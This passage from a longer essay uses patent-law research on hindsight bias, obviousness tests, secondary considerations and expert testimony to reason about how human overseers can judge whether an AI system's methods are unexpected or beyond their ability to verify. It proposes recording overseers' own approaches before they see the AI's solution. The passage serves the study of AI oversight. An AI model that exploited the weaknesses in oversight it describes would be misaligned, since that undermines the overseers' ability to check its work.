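Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read of a British victory rated its relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale, and those who read of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.1. A patent judge may similarly focus on the earlier documents that lead towards the invention and overlook those that lead elsewhere.

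Fischhoff then told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely than uninformed students had, so trying to ignore it made no clear difference. Another 94 students guessed how other people had answered. Those who knew an outcome overestimated how likely uninformed people had thought it, by 8.7 points on average. Judges applying the obviousness test must make a very similar guess about what uninformed people would have thought.

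People also misremember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. When they tried to recall these estimates up to six months later, people overstated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. An overseer who says "I would have thought of that" may therefore be wrong even if sincere.

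FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 experiments and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The successful study, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, repeated the experiment in which people tried to ignore the outcome. It had 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, usually considered moderate. Its large sample counts in its favour, but Fischhoff's exact figures may not hold for other people and other questions.

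### Mandel's experiments on patents

*Patently Non-Obvious* (Mandel, 2006) reported the first experiment on hindsight bias in patent decisions. The participants were law students, and the scenarios came from two real lawsuits. In one, an inventor wanted to teach people to pitch a baseball without individual coaching, and the solution was a ball marked with finger positions. In the other, the problem was how to give a fishing lure a salty taste, and the solution was to add salt to the plastic.

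Every participant read about a page on the existing products and the problem. The foresight groups then said whether a solution would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill. The hindsight groups answered the same question after also reading a short description of the actual solution. According to Lunney and Johnson, 24% of the foresight group called a solution to the baseball problem obvious, compared with 76% of the hindsight group. For the lure, the shares were 23% and 59%.

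Mandel also tested instructions that described hindsight bias and warned participants against it, but they did not reduce the effect. He concluded that hindsight distorts patent decisions more than other legal judgements, and that courts may often apply the obviousness requirement too strictly.

These gaps of 52 and 36 points aren't directly comparable to Fischhoff's 10.8, because Fischhoff averaged people's probability estimates while Mandel counted yes-or-no verdicts. A small shift in what people believe can change many verdicts if their beliefs were close to the threshold between yes and no.

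*Patently Non-Obvious II*, a follow-up Mandel wrote while *KSR* was before the Supreme Court, tested the effect of instructing participants to apply the Federal Circuit's teaching, suggestion or motivation test. Mandel found no sign that the test made people uphold patents on obvious inventions, as its critics said, but he also could not show that it reduced hindsight bias, as its supporters claimed. Another experiment found that working through the *Graham* inquiries did not solve the problem of hindsight bias either.

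Mandel recommended keeping the rule, arguing that the harm from hindsight was proven while the harm from the rule was conjecture. He added that the rule might still help with complex technology, which his simple scenarios did not test. But both of his findings are what one would expect if the instruction had little effect on anyone.

### Lunney and Johnson's criticism

Lunney and Johnson doubt that Mandel measured a bias. They point out that he asked the two groups different questions. The foresight group had to say whether *a* solution would be obvious, and so had to consider whether there was one, while the hindsight group only had to judge the solution it was given.

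They also object that participants had too little information. A law student who reads one page about fishing lures lacks a lure maker's skill, and may focus on the solution because it is the only part that is easy to understand. At a real trial, the patent owner's lawyers describe the long hours and failed attempts, and the other side explains how earlier products led to the invention. In the real baseball case, the jurors knew the solution and still found that the challenger had not proved it obvious.

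Their deeper objection is that a difference between two groups is not enough to show bias, which means a departure from the correct answer. In each of the real cases, two judges thought the invention obvious and two did not. If the questions were that close, 76% and 59% may be nearer the truth than 24% and 23%. Lunney and Johnson admit this comparison is imperfect, because the courts' fear of hindsight may have influenced the real decisions.

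They then ran their own experiment with students. The problem was to design a cheap toothbrush that cleans between the teeth as well as floss does, and behind them as well as an ultrasonic brush does.

| What the students saw before judging | Share who called the solution obvious |
|---|---|
| The problem only | 48% |
| The problem and the actual solution | 70% |
| The problem and four possible solutions, one of them the actual one | 38% |
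| The same four, after writing down their own ideas | 58% |

The students who saw four possible solutions knew that someone had developed and patented one of them, but not which one. Their 38% is statistically indistinguishable from the 48% of those who saw only the problem. Writing down ideas first raised the share to 58%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 70% of those who saw the actual solution. Lunney and Johnson suggest that unskilled people overestimate how hard a technical problem is, and that trying to solve it makes them think more like skilled people. They suggest that seeing the solution has a similar effect, so hindsight would correct the original error rather than add a new one.

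The data are too limited to support that conclusion. With groups of about fifty, 58% is also compatible with the 48% in the group that saw only the problem. The comparison between 48% and 38% has the flaw they criticised in Mandel's study, because it compares a question about any solution with one about a particular solution. The order of the four solutions also mattered. Among students who had not written anything, 90% called the first solution obvious and 6% the last. Among those who had written down their ideas, the shares were 56% and 48%.

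Hindsight still seems to have influenced some of the answers. Of the fifty students asked for their own ideas, thirteen wrote none, and seven of those thirteen then called the actual solution obvious. They may have thought that a dental expert would have found it, but they had no ideas of their own to support that view.

Despite the criticism, more people still called a solution to the baseball, lure and toothbrush problems obvious once they had seen it. It is unclear how large this gap would be at a real trial, and whether patent law should prefer the judgment made before or after seeing the solution. Lunney and Johnson argue that patents should reward inventions that turned out to be hard, since easy ones need no extra incentive. On that view, how the work turned out is useful evidence.

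Overseers have a different purpose, which makes the correct answer easier to define. Their proposals before seeing the AI's solution are direct evidence of whether its method is unexpected, while anything they say afterwards is only a reconstruction. The objection about skill still applies, because a panel that knows too little about a problem will find almost every solution unexpected.

### Why unfamiliar fields may make it worse

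Tan (2023) argues in *The Road Not Taken* that an invention is more likely to seem obvious in hindsight if it comes from a field unfamiliar to its inventor. Such an inventor faces many possible paths and has little knowledge to show which will succeed. Someone who evaluates the invention later knows that one path worked, and finds it hard to appreciate why a sensible person might have preferred another. The evaluator therefore overlooks more uncertainty when the inventor faced more of it.

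Tan's evidence comes from accepted and rejected patent applications, including applicants' written objections to obviousness rejections and cases in which the examiner then reversed the rejection. A reversal is a reasonable sign that the examiner had first overestimated how obvious the invention was, but a persuasive lawyer could also cause one. The data therefore support the theory but measure hindsight less directly than an experiment would.

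Complexity can also bias people toward finding an invention nonobvious. *Nonobviousness* (2008), a commentary on research about the requirement, describes a "wow" factor, in which complicated technology awes jurors and makes them more willing to uphold a patent. Examiners may be less easily awed because they read applications for a living. AI overseers could react either way, depending on how much they know and whether the system presents its method simply. A short, clean explanation of a very unusual method probably carries the greatest risk of hindsight bias, because it leaves out the failed attempts.

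### Remedies in court

#### Warnings

Warning people about hindsight bias has a poor record of reducing it. One warning did work in a commercial case with mock jurors, when the defence lawyer told them that the other side wanted them to be "Monday morning quarterbacks", an American term for people who criticise decisions once they know the result. This significantly reduced the bias, according to 271 Blog's *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006), which summarises Mandel's work. But the same approach failed when the question was obviousness. Educating jurors and giving them stronger incentives also failed. Conklin's *Mitigating Hindsight Bias* (2022) quotes an earlier study of lawsuits against auditors, which found that attempts to discover effective remedies had been "largely unsuccessful".

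#### Documented reasons

A more common safeguard is to require reasons, which the USPTO does even when examiners rely on common sense. But someone who already knows the solution can usually find a reason that leads to it, and Fischhoff's results suggest that the reason will seem more important than it would have without that knowledge.

The teaching, suggestion or motivation test is stricter, because the reason has to predate the invention. Critics said that the test missed obvious steps nobody had written down. Mandel replied that courts also accepted unwritten reasons. 271 Blog's *Experimenting With KSR v. Teleflex* (2006) reports a study by the legal scholar Christopher Cotropia that supports him. Over three years, only four of the Federal Circuit's decisions upholding patents as nonobvious appeared to ignore such reasons, though one of them was *KSR*.

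Lunney and Johnson think the fear of hindsight did more damage than that count suggests. They measured how often obviousness was the reason when patent owners sued and lost. The share was about 65% from the 1940s to 1982, when the Federal Circuit began work. It averaged less than 15% from 1984 to 2001, fell below 5% in 2005, and recovered to almost 20% after *KSR*. They prefer this measure to the overall rate at which patent owners win. Parties tend to settle cases with a clear answer, so when the law changes, they settle different cases and the overall win rate hardly moves.

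The figures show that obviousness became a much less important defence, but not how much of the decline came from fear of hindsight bias. Lunney and Johnson attribute the decline partly to the Federal Circuit's view of patents as ordinary property. Still, a strong correction for hindsight bias can do harm if nobody checks whether it has gone too far.

#### Starting from the problem

Mandel's research found that starting from the problem and the prior art instead of the invention substantially reduced the bias. 271 Blog compares this with the European approach, but the two are only partly alike, because a European examiner has already seen the solution when defining the objective technical problem. A rule against including pointers to the solution in that problem limits the resulting bias, though the examiner still knows the solution.

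Stating the problem can reveal part of the invention. IPWatchdog describes a case in which the inventor's contribution included recognising and framing the problem, so anyone given that problem starts with some of the inventor's work already done. *Mintz* addresses this by requiring proof that a skilled person would have both recognised the problem and found the solution obvious.

#### Splitting the trial

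Mandel proposed hiding the invention from jurors for as long as possible:

1. Before the trial, the judge decides which prior art is relevant, which expert evidence the jury may hear and what problem the inventor faced. The jury is not present.
2. The jury hears about the prior art, the skilled person's knowledge and the problem. Nobody may mention the invention.
3. The jury decides whether any solution would have been obvious. If not, the inventor's solution was not obvious either, and the patent survives this challenge.
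4. If the jury thinks some solution was obvious, it learns what the invention was and decides whether that particular solution was obvious. Jurors may also have to write down reasons why the invention might not have been achieved.

This would do more than a warning, because jurors cannot be influenced by a solution they have not seen. 271 Blog (2006), a later post on the proposal, claims that splitting the decision produces "far more accurate" results. That claim assumes the foresight answer is correct, which Lunney and Johnson dispute. Jurors who know little about a field may think no solution is obvious because they cannot think of one, and step 3 would then end the challenge too early.

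The proposal also works only with juries, which decided over 70% of American patent trials at the time. A judge who decides alone has to know the invention to run the case. Mandel recommended splitting the decision at the patent office as well, which would presumably require one person to read the application and another to judge the problem. Organisations that use AI have an advantage because they can often state the problem and question their overseers before any solution exists.

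### Which way overseers will err

Hindsight makes people more likely to judge a method obvious. If a panel uses obviousness to decide which AI methods need a closer look, it will pass methods that its members would never have proposed, including some they cannot recognize as sound. It will therefore flag too few methods.

Adding more overseers does not solve this if they all see the answer first. Suppose three people vote independently on whether a method was obvious, and each has the same chance of saying yes as the students in the experiments. A simple calculation gives the chance that at least two of them say yes:

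| Solution | One person, before → after seeing it | Majority of three, before → after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked baseball | 24% → 76% | 15% → 85% |
| Salty lure | 23% → 59% | 13% → 63% |
| Toothbrush | 48% → 70% | 47% → 78% |

Voting cancels out errors that differ from person to person but strengthens errors that most people share. Real overseers will differ from these students and may influence one another, so the figures illustrate the direction of the problem, not its size.

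Mistakes also have different consequences here than in patent law. A court that wrongly calls an invention obvious takes a right away from an inventor, while a panel that wrongly calls an AI's method obvious may approve something that none of its members understand. If the panel wrongly calls a method non-obvious, the result is an unnecessary check. Overseers should therefore worry more about hindsight than courts do, as long as the extra checks do not take up all their time.

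An expert can find a step surprising and, almost at once, feel that it was inevitable. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, who proved the Riemann hypothesis with the AI model Claude in 2026, wrote that Claude's contributions near the end left him in awe. He thought Claude's suggestion for how many times to repeat one construction would make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs, then added, "And yet, what else could it be?" A panel that heard only the last remark might have recorded the step as obvious. This one example doesn't show how common the reaction is, and Alpöge may simply have meant that the choice was elegant.

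### Recording proposals first

The most promising remedy for overseers is to write down their own approaches before they see the AI's. A workable protocol could run as follows:

1. Someone who has not seen the AI's answer writes down the problem and removes any hints about how to solve it.
2. Each overseer receives the problem and the background material that a competent practitioner would have. Working alone, the overseer lists the approaches they would try, the ones they would reject, and why.
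3. The overseers discuss the problem and add any approaches that emerge from the discussion.
4. The organisation stores the lists so that nobody can change them.
5. The overseers see the AI's answer, and someone who did not write the lists compares its method with them.
6. If the method matches no proposed approach, the panel treats it as unexpected and checks whether its members can recognize it as sound.

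The fourth step is necessary because people misremember their own predictions. In the third step, the panel holds a discussion so that it gets credit for what its members can work out together. The discussion comes after the private lists so that one confident person does not shape everyone's ideas.

The panel should keep the comparison in step 5 rather than take a new vote on whether the method was obvious. In Lunney and Johnson's experiment, 58% of students who had written down their own ideas called the actual solution obvious, against 38% of those who had not. Writing ideas down first therefore does not protect later opinions from hindsight, but it helps by leaving a record that those opinions cannot change.

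Hindsight can also affect the comparison. If an overseer wrote "make the database faster by storing some results" and the AI invented an unusual way to choose which results to store, the two may look like the same idea afterwards. The organisation should decide beforehand how specific a match must be. For important decisions, it could also mix the AI's method with several other plausible methods and ask someone who doesn't know which one the AI chose to match each to the lists. The methods should appear in random order, since the toothbrush study suggests that position can greatly change people's judgements.

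An empty or very short list may mean that the problem is hard, that the overseer had too little time, or that the overseer lacks the necessary skill. The method should still go to the next check, but the organisation should not report it as beyond competent people until better-qualified overseers have tried the problem. Even a good list will miss some approaches that its author would have found with another hour's work, so the protocol will tend to call too many methods unexpected. That is a safer error than the one hindsight produces, but it adds to the panel's work.

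The protocol is too slow to use for every line of code or small decision. An organisation could use it for high-stakes tasks and a random sample of the rest, then compare the results with what overseers say when they see the answer first. The difference would show how much hindsight affects its own staff, which would be more useful than figures from law students judging a baseball invention. It should repeat the measurement periodically, because overseers who have often seen an AI system use a method may start to propose it themselves.

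AI agents raise a further difficulty when they choose their own intermediate problems. An agent told to reduce a factory's energy use might decide to redesign the delivery schedule, and its overseers may first learn of that problem from the solution. A colleague could extract the scheduling problem and give it to people who have not seen the agent's work. But choosing to look at deliveries may have been the unexpected part, so those people should also receive the original instruction and say which problems they would have tackled.

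## Secondary considerations as evidence that an invention was not obvious

A list that overseers write before they see an AI's answer is useful because the answer cannot have influenced it. Courts rarely have such a list, but they can often find out what people in the field did before an invention appeared, such as whether they wanted a solution for years, tried and failed to find one, or announced that it would never work. In *Graham v. John Deere*, the Supreme Court called such evidence *secondary considerations*. The Court thought that judges without technical training would find it easier to follow than technical documents, and that it could help them resist hindsight.

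### What each kind of evidence suggests

If people in a field wanted a solution for years without finding one, it was probably hard to find. This is the inference from *long-felt need*. In 1876, the Supreme Court relied on it to uphold a patent on setting artificial teeth in vulcanite, a hard rubber. Dentists knew the properties of vulcanite and had long discussed the problem in their journals, but none had worked out how to use the material. The inference fails if something other than difficulty kept the need unmet. *Nonobviousness*, a 2021 article by the legal scholar Dmitry Karshtedt, gives the example of an ingredient that was once too expensive. Being the first company to act when its price falls is a sign of good management rather than inventiveness.

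The *failure of others* is usually stronger evidence, because it shows that people tried. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that if competent experimenters had long searched for a solution in the hope of profit, finding it took uncommon talent. The failures count only if they happened because the problem was technically hard, rather than because of, for example, a budget cut. A challenger can also reply that those who failed had not read the relevant prior art, since the law presumes that the skilled person has.

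*Expert scepticism* suggests that skilled people would not have expected an approach to work. In a 2018 dispute between the University of California and the Broad Institute over genome editing, the Federal Circuit was persuaded by experts' doubts and earlier failures that skilled people had no reasonable expectation of success.

*Unexpected results* matter most in chemistry, where a small change to a compound can alter its properties in ways chemists fail to predict. If a compound works much better than they would have predicted, they probably had less reason to make it. But a good result is unexpected only if people expected something worse. In *Forest Laboratories v. Sigmapharm* (2019), the patent owner cited a drug's low toxicity, but the Federal Circuit did not count this as unexpected because nothing in the prior art suggested the drug would be toxic.

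*Commercial success* is indirect evidence that an invention was not obvious. If a product makes a lot of money, other companies had a motive to invent it earlier, and their failure to do so suggests that they couldn't. *Copying*, *licensing* and *praise* by rivals suggest that the rivals lacked the invention and thought it valuable. Praise from a competitor can be convincing because the patent's owner may later use it against that competitor in court. A licence is often weaker evidence because it may be cheaper than a lawsuit.

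*Near-simultaneous invention* counts against the inventor, because a solution that several people reach independently at about the same time was probably within an ordinary practitioner's reach. But Karshtedt points out that when two future Nobel laureates make the same invention, this hardly shows that an ordinary practitioner could have made it.

A lack of secondary considerations generally does not count against an inventor. Graham had none to offer for his plough clamp, because he never sold the patented version.

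### The battery that experts did not believe in

The best-known example of expert disbelief comes from *US v. Adams* (1966), which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on the same day as *Graham*. The case concerned a battery of magnesium and cuprous chloride, which the Court later used as an example in *KSR*. Bert Adams had developed it over several years of experiments at home. The user could store it dry indefinitely and start it within half an hour by adding water. Its voltage stayed almost constant however quickly the user drew current, and it was powerful for its size and weight. Once started, it could not be switched off and kept giving off a lot of heat, but the heat also allowed it to work at −65°F (−54°C).

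Adams applied for a patent in December 1941 and told the Army and Navy about the battery less than a month later. Army Signal Corps scientists watched demonstrations, ran further tests themselves and did not believe the battery was workable. In December 1942, George Vinal, an eminent government expert, wrote that Adams was making "unusually large claims" about the battery's output and that his graphs were "far from convincing". Vinal saw no reason to consider the battery further until Adams had better data.

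In November 1943, the Signal Corps decided that the battery was feasible after all. The government ordered it from several companies but did not tell Adams, despite his repeated requests. He found out in 1955, when he examined a battery that one of those companies had made. The government refused to pay him in 1960, and he sued.

In court, the government argued that the battery was obvious. Batteries with zinc and silver chloride were old, and it claimed that earlier documents showed how to replace the zinc with magnesium and the silver chloride with cuprous chloride. The U.S. Supreme Court found that the documents showed much less:

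- Wood's patent proposed a magnesium electrode but reported that all the earlier attempts its author knew of had failed. It did not suggest cuprous chloride or a battery that runs on water.
- Codd's treatise listed magnesium in a table of materials and used it in an example with an acid that would have destroyed it within minutes.
- Wensky's patent used cuprous chloride, but as a salt dissolved in the fluid of a battery with zinc and copper electrodes.
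- Skrivanoff's patent of 1880 combined magnesium with a paste made partly from cuprous chloride. When Adams's expert followed its instructions, the attempt to make the paste electrode started a fire, and the attempt to assemble the battery caused an explosion.

The Court reasoned that if Adams had only swapped equivalent materials, his battery would have performed like the old ones. To try his combination, a skilled person had to ignore two accepted beliefs. One was that a battery was impractical if it heated up in normal use and kept running when nobody was drawing current. The other was that water-activated batteries worked only with fluids that harm magnesium. The Court thought these beliefs would have deterred anyone from investigating. It added that experts had disbelieved the invention and that several later recognized its importance, some by patenting improvements to it. The Court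 upheld the patent, with one justice dissenting.

The experts in *Adams* still doubted the battery after they had seen it. Karshtedt suggests using *scepticism* for a prediction that an approach will fail, and *disbelief* for a refusal to accept that a finished invention works. The difference matters for oversight because scepticism shows that a method is unexpected, while disbelief suggests that competent people cannot yet recognize it as sound. Even so, disbelief is only a reason to investigate. The Signal Corps took almost two years to accept a battery whose voltage and output it could measure, and an overseer who treated the experts' first reaction as final would have rejected a very good solution.

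### Linking the evidence to the invention

Secondary considerations help an inventor only if they concern the invention itself. Courts call this link a *nexus*. The USPTO's *716.03 Commercial Success* (2022), part of its manual for examiners, defines it as a "factually and legally sufficient connection" between the evidence and the claimed invention. In *KSR*, for example, the patent's owner relied on its sales but failed to show which of the pedals it sold had the patented feature.

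A dispute between two makers of bicycle parts, FOX Factory and SRAM, shows how a court tests for a nexus. SRAM had patented a chainring, the toothed disc that engages the chain, with alternating narrow and wide teeth that kept the chain in place. The patent office's appeal board found that earlier documents disclosed everything in the patent's main claims, and that a skilled person had a reason to combine those documents. But SRAM's X-Sync chainrings had sold well and won praise in the industry. The board presumed that the patented features were responsible for this success and upheld the patent, according to Finnegan (2019), the law firm that represented FOX.

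The Federal Circuit set this decision aside. It held that a court may presume a nexus only if the product is "essentially the claimed invention", according to IP Update's *Practicing Product Must Be Essentially Claimed Invention to Link Secondary Considerations* (2020). The X-Sync chainrings had other important features that were not in these claims. One was teeth that filled more than 80% of the gaps in the chain, which SRAM had claimed in a different patent, according to Midpage's *Fox Factory Inc v SRAM*. Cyclists might have liked the chainrings because of those teeth. Without the presumption, SRAM had to prove that the features in these claims had produced the sales and praise.

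Under the USPTO's *MPEP § 716.01(b)*, an owner who has to prove a nexus can show that the claimed combination as a whole explains the evidence, without tracing everything to a single new part. The section also cites a second ruling between the same companies, from 2020, which SRAM won. In that case the evidence did connect the product's success to the disputed feature, so scepticism, later praise and long-felt need could all count in SRAM's favour.

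### How much weight it deserves

The Federal Circuit requires courts to consider this evidence whenever a party offers it, but its judges disagree about when to weigh it and how much it should count. Some weigh it together with the prior art from the start. Others first decide whether the prior art alone makes the invention look obvious, and then ask whether the secondary considerations change that conclusion.

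The argument for weighing all the evidence together is that a provisional conclusion is hard to change. In a 2012 decision about the drug cyclobenzaprine, which 717 Madison Place's *Article Suggestion* quotes, the Federal Circuit warned that a judge or juror who forms a hunch that an invention was obvious may "construct a selective version of the facts" to support it. Judge Jimmie Reyna argued similarly in his dissent in *Intercontinental Great Brands v. Kellogg* (2017). The majority allowed the two-step order, as long as the judge considers all the evidence before reaching a final decision.

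*Agrizap v. Woodstream* (2008) suggests that Reyna's worry is justified. The patent covered an electric trap in which the rat's body completes the circuit. According to the patent's owner, the company it was suing had spent about a year on its own design before giving up. The Federal Circuit found that the invention differed from an earlier device only in its type of switch. It then briefly dismissed the evidence of sales, copying and long-felt need, and did not mention the failed project. The evidence might not have saved the patent, but the court never explained why it was insufficient.

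The two-step order does not always have this effect. In *Transocean v. Maersk* (2012), a case about offshore drilling, the Federal Circuit first accepted that the prior art made the invention look obvious, but then upheld the patent because of the industry's scepticism, later praise and other such evidence. The court remarked that this rarely happens.

Critics' strongest case is against commercial success. Karshtedt cites two legal scholars, Edmund Kitch and Robert Merges, who argued that an owner must prove several things before good sales count as evidence that an invention was not obvious. Customers must have bought the product for its patented feature, not because of advertising or something else in the product. Other companies must also have seen the demand, tried to meet it and failed for technical reasons. Market power can also undermine this evidence. The USPTO's *§716.03(b) Commercial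 Success Derived From Claimed Invention* cites a 2023 case in which existing patents had kept other companies out of the market, so their absence was little evidence of how hard the invention was.

These objections apply much less to the failure of others. Merges himself thought such failures could strongly support a patent if the people who failed had seriously pursued the same problem. A documented failure is direct evidence that people wanted the solution, looked for it and did not find it, which avoids most of the guesswork involved in interpreting sales. Courts would do better to weigh each kind of evidence separately than to trust or distrust the whole category.

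### Evidence from before and after the invention

Karshtedt proposes that courts classify evidence by whether it arose independently of the invention or in response to it, rather than as primary or secondary. Long-felt need, failed attempts, earlier scepticism and near-simultaneous inventions are independent, and they show directly what the field found difficult. Sales, copying, licensing and praise are responses. They can support an inference about the earlier state of the field, but the inventor has to establish the link, in effect a nexus to the time before the invention.

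Courts usually use the date of the patent application to decide which evidence counts, but it matters more whether the evidence is independent of the invention. If a rival who has not heard of the invention keeps working on the same problem for another year and fails, that failure is even better evidence of difficulty, since the field has presumably learned more in the meantime. Karshtedt thinks the Federal Circuit erred on this point in *Hybritech* (1986). The court disregarded at least five publications and patent applications by others who had developed the same invention, because they appeared after the filing date, but it counted the product's later sales in the owner's favour.

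Evidence that arises after an invention is made can still help show whether it was obvious at the time. Karshtedt borrows a comparison from the legal scholar Maggie Wittlin, who wrote about contracts that fix in advance what one side will pay for breaking them. If a court has to decide whether that sum was reasonable when the parties signed, the actual loss is useful evidence, because people who know their business can predict losses to some extent. But the actual loss would be misleading if prices had risen suddenly in a way nobody could foresee. Similarly, an inventor can strengthen evidence of high sales by showing that investors had earlier refused to fund the project because it seemed too risky.

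Surprising properties discovered years after an invention are especially doubtful evidence that it was not obvious. In a 1964 student note, Marion Western pointed out that a company could keep testing any compound until it found something unexpected, then argue that the compound had never been obvious. The discovery might only reflect how long the company had kept testing.

The scheme has a weakness in its treatment of witnesses. Karshtedt counts an expert's trial testimony about what the field knew before an invention as direct evidence of that period, but accepts that hindsight may distort it because the expert already knows the solution. A doubt written down before the invention deserves more trust than one the same person recalls afterwards.

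### What an overseer has at the moment of decision

An overseer usually has to decide before anyone has used an AI's solution, so much of the evidence that patent owners rely on does not exist yet.

| Evidence in patent law | Equivalent for an AI system's solution | Does it exist when the overseer decides? |
|---|---|---|
| Long-felt need | How long people have wanted a solution | Yes |
| Failure of others | Attempts by people and earlier models | Yes, if someone kept records |
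| Expert scepticism | Experts' earlier predictions that the approach would fail | Yes, if someone recorded them |
| Disbelief | Experts' reactions when they see the solution | Yes, if the overseer asks them |
| Unexpected results | Performance far above what people predicted | Only if the overseer can test the solution first |
| Near-simultaneous invention | The same method from people or models working independently | Yes, if the organisation arranges it |
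| Commercial success | Later adoption | No |
| Copying, licensing and praise | Later use or approval by other teams | No |

Most of these signs concern whether a method is unexpected. Only experts' disbelief bears directly on whether they can recognize the method as sound, so an overseer should ask for experts' reactions and record them even when there is plenty of other evidence.

Evidence that others failed also needs a nexus to the method itself. Suppose a company's planners have tried for years to shorten its delivery routes, and an AI system then succeeds. If the system had live traffic data that the planners never saw, the data may explain its success, and the method may be ordinary. The company could test this by giving the planners the same data. Greater computing power or more time may also explain the success, because a system that tries a million routes may be using a method that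 any planner would have chosen with enough patience.

Failures by competent people are more relevant than failures by earlier models, because an overseer wants to know whether a method is beyond people. An earlier model's failure shows that the problem was hard for that model, and models improve so quickly that a failure from last year may not be much evidence about today's models.

#### Agreement between models

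In patent law, near-simultaneous invention suggests that an invention was obvious if the inventors worked independently from the same public knowledge. An organisation can create something similar by giving the same problem to several AI models separately. But the models are often not independent, because their developers train them on much of the same text. If two models choose the same method, it may be because both learned an unusual trick from the same obscure paper, not because the method was obvious.

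Suppose a model finds an easy method 80% of the time and a hard method 20% of the time.

- One model's success is four times as likely if the method is easy (80% against 20%).
- If two models are truly independent, both succeed 64% of the time with an easy method and 4% with a hard one, so their agreement is 16 times as likely if the method is easy.
- If shared training makes the second model always do what the first does, the figures are 80% and 20% again, and the second model has added nothing.

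Real models will fall in between. Repeated runs of a single model will tend to be near the bottom of the range. Models from different developers are better, as long as none of them has seen another's answer or could find it online.

Two Nobel laureates could independently make the same invention without it being obvious to a person of ordinary skill. Similarly, if three of the most capable models find the same method, even entirely independently, it is within reach of such models, but competent people might never have thought of it. Agreement between models is therefore not a good reason for an overseer to clear a method as obvious. Agreement between people who worked separately would be much better evidence of obviousness.

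### The Erdős problems that already had solutions

The age of a problem is the easiest of these signs to look up, but it can be badly misleading. The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems, and another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, began to catalogue them on a website in 2023. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* puts the total at 1,217, with 652 still unsolved.

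In October 2025, Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, wrote that the company's GPT-5 model had found answers to ten problems "listed as open" and significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all had been open for decades.

eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing publications that solved the problems, which Bloom's site had listed as open only because he did not know of them. Weil deleted the post. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, called the affair an embarrassing blunder and wrote that the model had merely taken its answers from the internet. That is a little harsh, since finding papers that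 Bloom had missed is useful work, but the solutions came from people.

Other mathematicians had already solved the problems when Weil's announcement treated their age much as a patent owner treats long-felt need. If patents covered mathematics, a court would not have reached the question of obviousness, because the solutions were not new. Merges would also count failure as evidence only if many people had seriously tried to solve a problem, and a problem's place on a long list does not show that they had. An overseer who made the same mistake would have flagged ten solutions as beyond human reach even though mathematicians had already published them.

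In the months after this episode, AI tools helped reclassify about 100 Erdős problems as solved. In most of these cases the tools mainly searched the literature, but language models have also solved problems that were still open. Physics World describes how someone named Price solved problem 1196 by giving it directly to a language model. The episode therefore does not show that AI solutions to old problems are usually rediscoveries. An overseer could not tell a forgotten solution from a new one by the problem's date alone.

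Overseers should therefore search the prior art before they give any weight to a problem's age. One search should start from the problem and another from the AI's solution, because an old paper may describe the same idea in different words or solve the problem as part of something else. Hindsight may make loosely related papers from the second search look relevant, so someone should read each one and confirm that it contains the method. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than it seems, as Bloom's list shows. A successful search may also lead the overseer to people who understand the method well enough to check it.

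## Expert testimony when the judge knows less than the witnesses

An overseer who finds people able to check an AI system's method still has to decide whether to believe them. Patent trials raise the same difficulty, because many judges and most jurors have no training in the invention's field. Mandel argues in *A Nonobvious Comparison* that such people cannot accurately apply the obviousness test on their own, because they would have to take on another person's state of mind. In a field like synthetic biology, a lay judge would probably not understand even the gist of the problem.

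Technical training doesn't fully solve this problem. Mandel compared obviousness decisions by the patent office, where many decision-makers are technically trained, with those of federal judges. People in similar positions disagreed strikingly often, and the data did not suggest that technically trained people were better at taking the skilled person's view. Training may help someone understand the evidence, but they still have to guess what ordinary practitioners would have thought.

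### Who may speak for the skilled person

Courts rely on expert witnesses to describe what a skilled person would have thought, and they require those witnesses to have at least ordinary skill themselves. The Federal Circuit applied this rule strictly in *Kyocera Senco Industrial Tools Inc. v. International Trade Commission* (2022). The case concerned nail guns, and the definition of the skilled person required at least two years' experience designing them. Kyocera's witness, John Pratt, had advanced engineering degrees and long experience with other fastener-driving tools. When asked whether he had designed powered nailers, he answered, "Not nailers." An administrative judge let him testify about one kind of infringement but not another. The Federal Circuit held that he should not have testified from the skilled person's point of view at all.

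The result depended on the definition of ordinary skill, which Kyocera had not contested. If the definition had required experience with fastener-driving tools in general, Pratt would probably have qualified, though his testimony would have been no better or worse. The court set no upper limit on skill, since it would be absurd to exclude witnesses for knowing too much.

In *Osseo Imaging, LLC v. Planmeca USA Inc.* (2024), the Federal Circuit also declined to require that witnesses had the necessary skill at the time of the invention. The patents covered X-ray imaging systems and dated from 1999. Planmeca argued that the patent owner's witness, Omid Kia, had gained the required experience only eight to ten years later. The court replied that a witness can acquire the skill later and still learn what practitioners knew at the earlier date. The other side can raise the gap in cross-examination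 to weaken the witness's credibility.

Letting experts testify even if they gained their skill after the invention is practical, because otherwise witnesses on older patents would become scarce. But someone who joined a field after an invention became common may never have known the field without it. That matters little in deciding whether a machine infringes a patent, the main dispute about Kia's evidence, but it matters more in deciding what people would have found obvious.

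### The judge as gatekeeper

A qualified expert can still give a worthless opinion. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert testimony in American federal courts, sets conditions for the opinion as well as the witness. The testimony must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. The judge cannot check these conditions if the expert does not explain the conclusion. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court described the trial judge's task as *gatekeeping*, and a 2000 amendment added that task to the rule.

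A further amendment in 2023 clarified that the side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the conditions. The committee responsible for the rule thought that many courts had been leaving juries to decide whether an expert had enough facts, when the judge should have decided that first.

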